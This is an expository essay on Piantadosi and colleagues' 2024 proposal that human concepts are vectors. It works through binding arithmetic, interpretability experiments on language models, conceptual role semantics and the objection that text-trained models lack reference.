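# Steven Piantadosi's argument that human concepts are vectors

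## What does the paper claim, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In cognitive science, a concept is the mental representation that a person uses to think about a kind of thing, such as DOG or SEVEN. Researchers have argued for decades about what form this representation takes. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, propose that it is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be read as a point in a space. The space may have thousands or millions of dimensions, and ACCORDION, SEVEN and even the concept behind the word "that" are all points in it. A point has meaning only through its conceptual role, which is the part it plays among the other points and in the mental processes that operate on them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, had already applied this view of meaning to AI systems trained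 on text.

Piantadosi and six colleagues, all in psychology and neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley, published the article online on 7 August 2024 and in the September issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. It is a review and, apart from an informal trial of language models, rests on other people's experiments and models.

### Rival theories of concepts

According to the classical theory, as defined in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, a concept is a set of conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient for belonging to a kind. The concept EVEN NUMBER fits this theory well, but GAME does not. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) repeats Wittgenstein's point that games such as football, Go and Tetris seem to share no defining property, only overlapping resemblances.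 The classical theory also implies that every member of a kind is an equally good example of it, yet people classify trout as fish faster and more reliably than they do eels.

Prototype theory treats a concept as a summary of typical features. A thing belongs to the kind if it is close enough to the summary, so a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Exemplar models replace the summary with several remembered examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one for SPOON.

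Some concepts have little to do with features. Relational theories deal with concepts like CAUSE, which links two events. Lightning, for example, is a cause only in relation to its effects. On the "theory theory", a concept gets its content from an informal theory of some part of the world, as ELECTRON does from its ties to CHARGE and NUCLEUS. The language of thought hypothesis concerns how concepts combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a mental word for whales and a mental word for mammals, which join into a mental sentence whose meaning depends on the words and their arrangement. This hypothesis is compatible with several of the other theories because it doesn't specify what a single mental word contains.

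Concepts are harder to explain because people also know procedures, such as counting or taking a derivative, and make up categories on the spot, such as things to sell at a garage sale.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes how researchers who had debated whether concepts are prototypes, exemplars or theories came to accept that people use all three, even for the same subject on different occasions. Shea responds by separating the concept, a representation that can recur in many thoughts, from the varied information it gives access to. The philosopher Edouard Machery went further and concluded that there are no concepts. Piantadosi and colleagues argue instead that the variety lies in how concepts are used, and that one format can serve all the uses. In Shea's terms, their vector must both recur from thought to thought and carry the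 information. It must also allow degrees, as a prototype does, and combine with others, as a word does.

### Vectors, distance and cosine

Suppose someone counts how often the words "cat", "fox" and "dog" occur near "fur" and near "tail" in a pile of magazines. To use invented numbers, "cat" occurs four times near "fur" and three times near "tail", so it gets (4, 3). "Fox" gets (3, 4) and "dog" gets (8, 6). Each of these lists is a vector in a two-dimensional space, because it holds two numbers. One can mark the vector for "cat" on squared paper by going four steps right and three up. A third count would add a third dimension, height above the paper. A thousand counts would give a thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic works the same way.

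The distance between two vectors is the length of the straight line between their points. To find it, subtract number from number, square the differences, add them and take the square root:

- cat to fox: √((4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)²) = √2 ≈ 1.4
- cat to dog: √((4 − 8)² + (3 − 6)²) = √25 = 5

The cosine compares directions instead, as seen from the point (0, 0). Multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. A vector's length is its distance from (0, 0), which is 5 for "cat", 5 for "fox" and 10 for "dog":

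- cat and fox: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- cat and dog: (4 × 8 + 3 × 6) / (5 × 10) = 1

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The nearest neighbour of "cat" is "fox" by distance but "dog" by cosine, because "dog" occurs twice as often as "cat" but in the same proportions. Similarity in a vector space therefore depends on the measure. Psychologists also have other measures. Otsuka gives one that multiplies the plain difference on each dimension by a weight and adds up the results, so that a dimension can count for more or less in a given comparison.

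### From colour judgments to language models

The magazine example computed similarities from counts, whereas the psychologist Roger Shepard started with the similarities. Multidimensional scaling, as described in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013), takes people's judgments of how alike pairs of things are and represents the things as points whose distances reflect those judgments. Shepard published an early procedure in 1962, and Joseph Kruskal improved on it two years later. A computer program moves the points until the distances fit the judgments as closely as possible. In one common version only the order of the judgments matters, so the pair people found most alike should end up closest together.

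The standard illustration uses judgments that Gösta Ekman published in 1954. According to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*, 31 people rated all 91 pairs of 14 colours on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). The colours ranged in wavelength from 434 nanometres (violet) to 674 nanometres (red). Wavelength varies along a line, but scaling the pairwise ratings arranges the colours in a circle on a plane. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) reproduces this result.

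Rostami (2026), in *The ecological collapse of color*, tested Ekman's ratings for closed loops and found an open horseshoe rather than a complete circle, with red and violet still well apart. The loop closed only in a fuller set of colours that included the purples, which no single wavelength produces.

*Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* reports evidence that the colour circle reflects people's concepts of colour, not just their vision. Participants ranked the similarities of nine hues, sometimes from the names alone. Colour-blind participants' rankings produced a circle squashed along the red-green direction when they saw the colours, but the full circle when they had only the names.

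Rotating a finished map changes none of the distances between its points, so a point's coordinates mean nothing on their own and all the information is in the relations between points. Piantadosi and colleagues take this idea from Shepard and extend it from colours to everything people can think about. But the maps are weak evidence that the mind itself stores points. Shepard's 1980 overview, *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering*, which Piantadosi and colleagues cite, presents trees, clusters and spatial maps as complementary ways to show the structure in such data. People's judgments of similarity are also sometimes asymmetric, which distances cannot be, and Groenen and Borg point out that ordinary scaling treats the asymmetry as error.

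Piantadosi and colleagues do not present their view as new. The connectionists, who came after Shepard, model thought with networks of simple units loosely like neurons. These networks learn the numbers in their vectors. One, by James McClelland and Timothy Rogers, learns vectors for words such as "bird" and "penguin" and comes to sort them into categories. Latent semantic analysis, and later word2vec and GloVe, derived a vector for each word from large bodies of text rather than from judgments of similarity. *Vector-Space Models of Semantic Representation From a Cognitive Perspective* describes an explosive rise in the popularity of such models over two decades. Psychologists also have other geometric theories. In the conceptual spaces of *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, the meaning of most words other than nouns is a region within some domain, whereas Piantadosi and colleagues speak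 of a point.

Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, represent single words, phrases and whole passages as vectors. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-4 rate Ekman's 14 colours, and its ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ones. Scaling the ratings for an enlarged set of 23 colours produced the colour wheel. The result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers named each colour by a code that gives its red, green and blue content, and included three human ratings in every prompt as examples.

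Piantadosi and colleagues think there is now less reason to accept the old objection that networks of this sort cannot build structured thoughts out of parts. They point to language models, which handle sentences well, and to vector symbolic architectures, which carry out symbolic operations by arithmetic on vectors.

### The argument and its limits

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

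1. A format for concepts must support everything people do with them: judging similarity, listing features, sorting, defining, relating, theorising, following procedures, making up categories on the spot, and combining concepts into new thoughts.
2. Vectors can support all of this, at least in principle.
3. Vectors map plausibly onto neural activity. (The firing rates of a group of neurons already form a list of numbers.)
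4. So vectors are the most promising format for concepts.

The first premise assumes that a single format has to do all these jobs, which someone with Machery's doubts would deny. The support for the second premise is spread across different models, none of which has all the abilities.

The appeal to neural activity matters more to the argument than its few lines in the article suggest. Piantadosi and his coauthors explain that a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules can carry out any computation, and so can a system that only rearranges binary trees. If that ability were enough, both would be as good candidates for the format of thought as vectors. The reason they give for preferring vectors to other equally powerful systems is that vectors plausibly capture what neurons do.

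Piantadosi and his coauthors qualify their claim in several ways, including with the word "probably" in the title. They also leave open the large question of what kinds of evidence could distinguish vector-based models from the alternatives.

Another limit is that the claim applies to only one level of description. The vision scientist David Marr proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physical parts carry out those steps. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, retell Marr's example of an adding machine. The computational level covers the fact that the machine adds. The level of algorithm and representation covers whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and the level of implementation covers whether it runs on gears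 or circuits. The claim that concepts are vectors belongs to the second level, as does the claim that the machine uses binary.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis stresses that different hardware can run the same algorithm. In line with this, Piantadosi and colleagues say that the numbers in a concept vector could be the activations of neurons, but that the mapping need not be so direct. They admit that it is unclear whether an element of a vector corresponds to a synapse, a neuron or a whole brain region. This fits poorly with their argument, because the reason to prefer vectors to blinking grids comes from the level of implementation, where they commit themselves to least.

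Piantadosi and his co-authors do not endorse any existing model. In 2024, they judged that even the best language models struggled with causal reasoning, compositionality and analogy, and they acknowledged the criticism that such networks learn from unrealistically large amounts of data.

Finally, they want to unify the older theories, including the symbolic ones, rather than replace them. If they are right, a language of thought could exist with its sentences encoded as vectors, much as a computer stores English sentences in binary. This compatibility also makes the view hard to test, because an experiment showing that people think with rules and symbols would not count against it.

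### One store of concepts, many uses

The article's one figure sketches how a single set of vectors could serve many purposes. It shows a shared store of concept vectors in long-term memory at the top and, below it, a separate function for each task, which the authors call a projection. Each projection turns the shared vector into a smaller representation suited to its task, such as similarities, features, categories, definitions, or producing language.

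In a toy example, DOG is (4, 3, 9), WOLF is (4, 3, 1) and GOLDFISH is (1, 1, 9), where the first two numbers relate to bodily form and the third to life among people. A task about bodies uses a projection that keeps the first two numbers, so DOG and WOLF both become (4, 3). A task about pets keeps only the third, so DOG and GOLDFISH both become 9. The concepts stay the same, but their similarities change with the task. Real projections could be much more complicated, combining all the numbers in nonlinear ways.

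In the proposed scheme, the shared vectors are learned by adjusting them until they work well for all the tasks at once. Shepard's scaling, by contrast, fits its points to one task, judging likeness, and a language model fits its vectors to another, predicting words. If a child calls a wolf a pet and a parent corrects the mistake, the correction can change the stored vector for WOLF, and the child's descriptions of wolves will then use the changed vector too. Machine learning researchers call training on several tasks at once multitask learning, and have had success with it. Some tasks don't need their own trained function. Someone asked to "name objects in your office that start with M" can do so at once, and the authors suggest that language itself may set up the task.

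The scheme also resembles the "hub and spoke" account of how the brain stores meaning, which matches evidence from brain research and from patients. But the authors offer their scheme as a computational proposal, and it remains a sketch, without equations for the projections or a trained model.

The sketch also has to reconcile two demands on the same vectors. Judging similarity requires DOG to be closer to WOLF than to SEVEN. But many vector symbolic architectures start with random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to one another in a high-dimensional space, so DOG is about as far from WOLF as from anything else. Piantadosi and his coauthors suggest that each task might use its own projection of the shared vectors, and they leave the details to future work.

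## How can a list of numbers hold a structured thought?

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and built their attack on neural networks around it. Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book would lack it, because they could learn any phrase without learning the others. Real speakers always have it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinkers do too. They were also confident that nobody would find an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can't learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

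Their explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, JO, SAM and LOVES, in different arrangements. In a network with one unit for each whole thought, there is no reason why the two abilities should come together. The same is true of a list of features such as "John-as-agent" and "the-girl-as-patient", because "John-as-agent" is no more related to "John-as-patient" than to "has-a-handle".

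Engineers can build a network that assembles thoughts from parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted this, but said that such a network is only the machinery on which a symbol system runs. *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma in which they either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a language of thought, and so offer no alternative to one.

Piantadosi and colleagues answer with vector symbolic architectures, which they introduce through the birthplaces of two American presidents.

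### Binding by multiplication

A vector symbolic architecture gives every symbol a long random vector. In the simplest version, the vector contains only +1s and −1s. To bind two symbols, multiply their vectors number by number. To unbind them, multiply again: since +1 times +1 and −1 times −1 both make 1, multiplying twice by the same vector changes nothing. Piantadosi and his coauthors unbind by division, which comes to the same thing here. (With ordinary decimals division is risky, because dividing by numbers close to zero can inflate the noise enormously.)

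In the following example, a single list of eight numbers stores two facts, that Washington was born in Virginia and that Johnson was born in Texas. The signs + and − stand for +1 and −1.

| Vector | Its eight numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Washington | + − + + − − + − |
| Virginia | + + − + − + − − |
| Johnson | + − + − + + − − |
| Texas | + − − + + + + + |
| Virginia × Washington | + − − + + − − + |
| Texas × Johnson | + + − − + + − − |
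| Sum of the two products | 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0 |
| Sum × Johnson | 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 |

The last row is the answer to "Where was Johnson born?" Each of its nonzero entries has the same sign as the matching entry in Texas, though the two vectors aren't identical. Its cosine with Texas is 8 / (√8 × 4), or about 0.71, and its cosine with each of the other three vectors is 0, so Texas is the closest match. Multiplying the same sum by Washington gives a vector closest to Virginia, again with a cosine of about 0.71.

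This works because multiplying by Johnson turns Texas × Johnson back into Texas, while the other fact becomes Virginia × Washington × Johnson, a jumble that resembles no known symbol. Adding the two gives 2 or −2 in the positions where the jumble agrees with Texas and 0 where it disagrees.

The four vectors in the table are exactly perpendicular because they were chosen to be, and an eight-dimensional space can hold only eight such vectors. Real architectures instead use long random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular. If a computer fills two vectors with 10,000 coin flips each, they will agree in 5,000 places, give or take 50, so their cosine will be 0, give or take 0.01.

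With *k* stored pairs, the recovered vector is the right answer plus *k* − 1 jumbles, all equally long and nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, their sum is about √*k* times as long as the right answer, so the cosine between the recovered vector and the right answer is about 1/√*k*. This is 0.71 for two pairs, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred.

A cosine of 0.10 is enough to identify the right symbol if every wrong one scores lower. With 100,000 symbols to choose from, the highest-scoring wrong one will reach about 0.04, so a hundred pairs can be stored reliably. At 400 pairs, the right symbol's score drops to 0.05, give or take 0.01, and mistakes become common. Longer vectors raise the number of pairs that can be stored reliably. The system also needs a separate list of all its symbols, because the sum yields only a noisy copy that must be matched to a symbol on the list.

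### Who did what to whom

Virginia × Washington equals Washington × Virginia, but this causes no confusion because it is clear which is the president and which is the birthplace. Jo × Sam also equals Sam × Jo, and there the order matters because either person could fill either role.

The article's remark about causes has the same weakness. Piantadosi and his coauthors write that binding "cause" to its arguments could be as simple as adding the vectors. For "the lightning caused the fire", that would be LIGHTNING + CAUSE + FIRE, which is the same sum as FIRE + CAUSE + LIGHTNING, so nobody could tell from it which event caused which. Taken literally, the suggestion fails Fodor and Pylyshyn's test.

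Giving each role its own vector solves the problem. We can draw two more random vectors, CAUSER and EFFECT, and store LIGHTNING × CAUSER + FIRE × EFFECT. Multiplying by EFFECT now returns FIRE, with the usual similarity of 0.71, and swapping the two events produces a different vector. Permutation also works if we shift all the numbers in FIRE one place along before adding them to LIGHTNING, then shift the sum back to recover FIRE. The article lists permutation among the basic operations and reports that, together with addition and multiplication, it can represent lists, trees and graphs. So the architecture can pass the test, but not with the method the article suggests for causes.

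The tensor product, an older method that Paul Smolensky applied to binding in 1990, avoids the noise. It multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so that (4, 3) and (2, 1) give the four products 8, 4, 6 and 3. If the role vectors are perpendicular, one can recover each filler exactly. However, the result grows with each binding. Two vectors of 10,000 numbers produce 100 million products, and binding the result to a third vector, as one might for "Kim believes that Jo loves Sam", produces a trillion. Number-by-number multiplication keeps only the products of first with first, second with second and so on (8 and 3 in the small example). This keeps the result the same length as the original vectors but introduces the noise.

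### When similar concepts get mixed up

All this arithmetic depends on the vectors being unrelated, which conflicts with the need to keep the vectors for DOG and WOLF close together. The example of a third president shows how much damage this conflict can do.

Suppose the vectors for presidents resemble one another, as they should if they reflect what presidents have in common, and any two have a cosine of 0.8. The system stores the birthplaces of Washington (Virginia), Jefferson (Virginia) and Johnson (Texas), then looks up Johnson's. Multiplying by Johnson recovers Texas at full strength. But Washington × Johnson is +1 in nine places out of ten, so the Washington fact no longer turns into noise. It returns Virginia at 0.8 of full strength, and so does the Jefferson fact. Together they give Virginia a strength of 1.6 against 1 for Texas, so the system wrongly answers that Johnson was born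 in Virginia.

Piantadosi and his coauthors suggest a repair that uses a separate projection for each task. One version that would certainly work gives every concept vector two parts, one that is similar for similar concepts and one that is random, and uses the first for similarity judgments and the second for binding. But the random part is then an arbitrary label, much like a word, so the vector combines two formats instead of using a single one.

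Alternatively, the projection could map similar vectors to well-separated ones. But a function that moves DOG far from WOLF will also tend to move DOG far from a slightly garbled copy of itself, so the system would lose some of the tolerance for noise that makes vectors attractive.

Piantadosi and his coauthors also acknowledge the criticism that such schemes give composed thoughts the wrong similarities. If one stores "Jo loves Sam" as JO × LOVER + SAM × LOVED + LOVES, its cosine is one third with both "Sam loves Jo" and "Kim loves Lee", although most people would presumably find the two thoughts about Jo and Sam more alike. Adding the plain vectors for the two people to each sum, such as JO and SAM, changes the cosines to 0.6 and 0.2, which looks more sensible, but every extra term adds noise.

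### Binding inside trained networks

Vector symbolic architectures show what a designer can do with vectors, but not whether networks learn to bind things without a designer. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, treats the latter as the main question, since even Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that networks *can* implement symbols. Piantadosi and his coauthors could cite a 2019 paper by McCoy and colleagues, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, as a sign that recurrent networks may develop tensor-product binding during training. More recent work tests large language models by altering their internal vectors and seeing how their answers change.

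These models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each word (or piece of a word) at every layer. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 of them short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a text about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models named Alice as Eve's mother and treated Carol as Eve's daughter, so Eve had taken over Beth's role in the family. If the vectors for Eve had contained "has mother Daisy", the models should have named Daisy as her mother.

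To isolate the role, the researchers then subtracted the vector for a name in one role from the vector for the same name in another. This should cancel the name and leave only the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to one person's vector in a new family and subtracted it from another's, the models mostly answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

So addition can bind names to roles, but only because each name has its own vector. If everything were added into a single vector, (JO + LOVER) + (SAM + LOVED) would equal (SAM + LOVER) + (JO + LOVED), and the information about who loves whom would be lost again. In these models, a structured thought is therefore spread over several vectors rather than being one point in a space. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the vector at one word carries information about several entities in separate "slots", but that models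 make only limited use of the slots for earlier entities, which hurts their performance when a task needs several bindings at one word.

In another experiment, Qin and colleagues edited a few of the stored entries that models look up when answering, and planted a false memory that worked in only one direction. The models still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. This couldn't happen in the presidents example, where the single product Virginia × Washington is used to answer both "Where was Washington born?" and "Who was born in Virginia?"

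*Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention, the transformer's lookup mechanism, as a soft form of binding. It says attention is closest to a vector symbolic architecture when the role vectors are nearly perpendicular and each lookup draws on few words. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested models on lists of up to 20 pairs or triples, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Models found answers near the beginning and end of the list by their position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour and often led to a neighbouring entry, so the models also used the partner word and a direct pointer to the answer. In a vector symbolic architecture, by contrast, crowding would blur every pair equally, regardless of position.

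In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with new tokens. To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the tokens, they swapped the internal signature of one rule for that of the other and counted how often the answer flipped. It flipped 98% of the time when any token could play either role in training, but almost never when each token always played the same role. Networks trained with fixed roles still solved ordinary test problems, but those with a small vocabulary failed once the tokens changed roles. Surprisingly, a plain network without attention did as well as a transformer, with a flip rate of 100%.

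This supports the vector view, because nobody built the symbols into the networks. It answers Fodor and Pylyshyn less well, because they held that systematicity does not depend on what a thinker happens to have learned, and Li and Webb's networks were systematic only when their training was varied enough.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, concludes from work of this kind that language is partly regular and partly messy, and that language models succeed because they can treat grammar as nearly discrete and word meaning as graded. In one piece of evidence, researchers changed the activation of a single neuron in an older translation network, and every word in the Spanish for "the interested parties" switched from feminine to masculine, from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*.

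Boleda counts something as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling one linguistic construct, and concedes that the definition is fuzzy. The definition is also easy to meet. A switch for gender could meet it even if, unlike JO and LOVES, it couldn't enter into new combinations, so the binding experiments are better evidence for structured thought.

### A rival to the language of thought, or a way to build one?

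Supporters of the language of thought have meanwhile updated their own position. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, describe such a language by six properties that tend to occur together:

- discrete constituents, so that one can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact
- role-filler independence, so that JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved
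- predicates that apply to arguments, as in "Mary is tall"
- logical operators such as NOT and OR
- inferential promiscuity, meaning that the representations feed automatically into reasoning
- abstract content, such as BOTTLE without any particular shape or colour

They argue that tensor products violate role-filler independence, because the original elements don't keep their identity in the compound. The argument has some merit, since JO × LOVER is nearly perpendicular to JO and so doesn't contain JO the way a sentence contains a word.

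But one can operate on the roles without unpacking anything. Multiplying JO × LOVER + SAM × LOVED by LOVER × LOVED gives exactly JO × LOVED + SAM × LOVER, which turns "Jo loves Sam" into "Sam loves Jo". The same multiplication would work for any other couple. The scheme therefore has independence in the sense that operations on roles work regardless of what fills them, but not in the sense that the parts must be physically present in the whole.

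The better a vector scheme does on these six properties, though, the more it looks like a language of thought built from vectors. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, ask whether neural networks succeed partly because they implement the structures of a language of thought, and if so, which symbols and rules. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues include vectors among the many formats a mind may use, but they disagree with people who think that networks make symbols unnecessary.

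Piantadosi and his coauthors accept the second horn of the 1988 dilemma, that a network which explains structured thought does so by implementing a symbolic system. They point out that researchers devised vector symbolic architectures specifically to realise symbolic theories. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman as evidence for a language of thought. In these experiments, people learned invented words like "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with a full set of built-in logical operators matched the learners better than models that only compared examples. Piantadosi and his coauthors say that vectors add gradedness, the ability to combine structure with degrees of similarity.

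Whether they get it depends on how similar the vectors for similar concepts are. If the vectors used for binding are random, the distances between them mean nothing, any other labels would work as well, and the scheme merely implements a symbol system. If similar concepts have similar vectors, the distances matter, and thinkers should make mistakes like the one about Johnson's birthplace.

People do make some mistakes of this sort. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that when people track several moving objects, they sometimes swap a remembered feature between two that come too close together. They take the swaps as evidence that features are independent symbols. But a vector scheme in which nearby places have similar vectors would also produce swaps between objects that are close together. Pavlick sensibly suggests that in such disputes, the choice between symbols and their neural implementations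 matters only if they lead to different predictions about people, in which case experiments can decide.

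## What gives a vector its meaning, and what do language models show about it?

In the birthplace example, Texas was a row of eight plus and minus signs, and another row would have worked just as well. If concepts are vectors, something besides the numbers must make one vector mean TEXAS and another mean POSTAGE STAMP.

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that a vector gets its meaning from the concept's role among other concepts, an idea called conceptual role semantics. On this theory, people understand POSTAGE STAMP through LETTER, PAYMENT and DELIVERY. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages, and that intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. All of these would still be stamps, because the sender pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. Nobody who knows the word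 has considered every such case, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things a word refers to can't fix the concept. Related concepts also change together. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew without being taught that they could buy stamps with them.

An old objection is that defining concepts by their relations to one another is circular, like a dictionary that defines every word by other words. Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, accepts the circularity and tries to show with a working system that it does no harm. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that if all of a concept's relations contribute to its meaning, a stamp collector and a child don't share the concept STAMP, and perhaps no two people share any concept. One possible reply is that roles represented as vectors can be more or less alike, but this still requires a standard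 for how alike two people's roles must be for them to share a concept.

### Fractions made from whole numbers

The system depends on Church encoding, which means making the behaviour of one system reproduce that of another. The name comes from the logician Alonzo Church. Piantadosi and colleagues explain it with a computer processor that can add and multiply whole numbers but has no fractions. A programmer can store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b) and define two operations on pairs:

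- adding: (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)
- multiplying: (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

To add 1/2 and 1/3, the processor takes (1, 2) and (1, 3) and computes (1 × 3 + 1 × 2, 2 × 3), which is (5, 6), or 5/6. To multiply 1/2 by 2/3, it takes (1, 2) and (2, 3) and gets (2, 6), or 1/3. The program also has to treat (2, 6) and (1, 3) as equal, which it can do by checking that 2 × 3 = 6 × 1.

In the pair (1, 2), 1 is the numerator because of how the rule for adding uses it, not because of anything in the pair itself. The rule for multiplying would not be enough, because it treats both positions alike. If a programmer reversed every pair, (1, 2) × (2, 3) = (2, 6) would become (2, 1) × (3, 2) = (6, 2), which is the same answer reversed. In a processor that could only multiply, nothing would determine whether (1, 2) meant a half or two. So relations can fix a meaning, but only if there are enough of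 them and they are not too symmetrical.

### Logic from two rules

Piantadosi goes further and does without the whole numbers too. His starting point is combinatory logic, a system from the early twentieth century with two symbols, S and K, that have no meaning beyond these rules:

- K x y → x (keep x and drop y)
- S x y z → (x z) (y z) (give z to both x and y, then apply the first result to the second)

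One encoding makes K K stand for TRUE, K for FALSE, and S (S K S) (K K) for NOT. Applying NOT to any x gives

S (S K S) (K K) x → (S K S x) (K K x) → x K

because S K S x becomes K x (S x) and then x, while K K x becomes K. So NOT simply puts a K after whatever it applies to. TRUE followed by K is K K K, which reduces to K, or FALSE. FALSE followed by K is K K, or TRUE.

S and K can express any computation, including AND, OR, lists and counting. To show that a learner could find such encodings, Piantadosi wrote a program that takes a few facts and searches for expressions that satisfy them, preferring those that run fastest. From the order of the first four number words, it found a successor operation that produces new numbers indefinitely, and from the order of the seasons, it found one that loops back to the start. In another test, the facts described how two positive and two negative magnetic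 objects attract and repel one another. Given one more fact, that a new object and one of the negative objects attract each other, the program encoded the new object exactly like the positive ones, and so predicted how it would interact with all the others.

The facts in these tests were free of noise and already written as symbols, and Piantadosi admits he has no account of how the symbols connect with perception and action. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* uses combinatory logic to model how people learn, but it starts with addition, subtraction, multiplication and the numbers 0 to 3, so it doesn't test whether minds build such concepts from meaningless parts.

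In 2020, Piantadosi proposed that concepts consist of branching structures of S and K, which vectors could encode. By 2024, he was arguing that the vectors themselves are the concepts. The difference matters because changing one fact can completely change an S-and-K expression, and Piantadosi suspects that every system able to express all computations has this problem. Vectors can change gradually, which is one of their main attractions. The work on combinators shows that meaningless parts can take on roles, but those roles don't have degrees of similarity.

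Logic has a symmetry like the one in multiplying fractions. Every law still holds if one swaps TRUE with FALSE and AND with OR throughout. For example, "TRUE or FALSE is TRUE" becomes "FALSE and TRUE is FALSE", which is also correct. The relations among these symbols therefore don't determine which of them means truth. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* argues more generally that an encoded computation doesn't determine what mathematics it carries out or what that mathematics is about. Someone who lines up lengths of 2 and 3 on a slide rule to make 5, for instance, may be adding 2 and 3, or multiplying 100 by 1,000 if the lengths stand for powers of ten.

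A defender can answer that a whole mind has far more relations than a slide rule, and that few wholesale swaps would preserve them all. For instance, people act on what they take to be true, not on what they take to be false. But action involves the world outside the mind, so this answer no longer relies on relations between concepts alone.

### Text as evidence of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill apply the theory to large language models. People write "stamp" near "letter" because of how they think about the two, so the conceptual roles of stamps and letters help produce the text. A model that learns to predict text may therefore recover some of those roles, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a mathematical result by Norman Packard and colleagues showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system that moves in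 many dimensions from a record of only one dimension. The result makes their idea less far-fetched, but nobody has shown that text meets the conditions of such theorems.

On conceptual role semantics, meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so researchers have to examine those states to find out whether the model has meanings. Critics often argue that it can't because it only predicts words or because its training data contains only text, but neither fact settles the matter on this view. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who matched word vectors from different languages without any dictionary. This is possible if "dog", "cat" and "stamp" lie in roughly the same arrangement as their French counterparts, so that a computer can rotate one set of vectors until it fits the other. The work also shows how a large system can avoid the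 symmetry problem. The arrangement of a whole vocabulary is irregular enough to have one best fit, whereas a perfect circle fits onto another in infinitely many ways.

Much of Piantadosi and Hill's other evidence is about what models can do, such as tell coherent stories and answer factual questions. This evidence is indirect by their own standard, because different internal relations could produce the same answers.

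### The octopus that cannot find a coconut

The best-known objection comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They imagine an octopus that learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, because it knows how "coconut" relates to other words but not what any of them refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't acquire meanings.

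Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is not the key to meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, although people once thought they were two different things. People also meant something by "water" before they could identify it as H2O. They say the octopus likewise has part of the concept COCONUT but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

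These examples show that some concepts can do without a referent, but not that all of them could at once. PERPETUAL MOTION MACHINE combines MOTION and MACHINE, which do refer to things. People who had never heard of H2O could still point to water, while the octopus can't point to anything.

Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this. They treat reference as an optional part of a conceptual role which, like colour, matters for some concepts and not others. They also think that the most human-like understanding may require perceiving and acting in a world like ours. They still disagree with Bender and Koller, because they think a system has some meaning even before any of its words connect to things, and that each new connection adds more.

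### How much of perception is in text?

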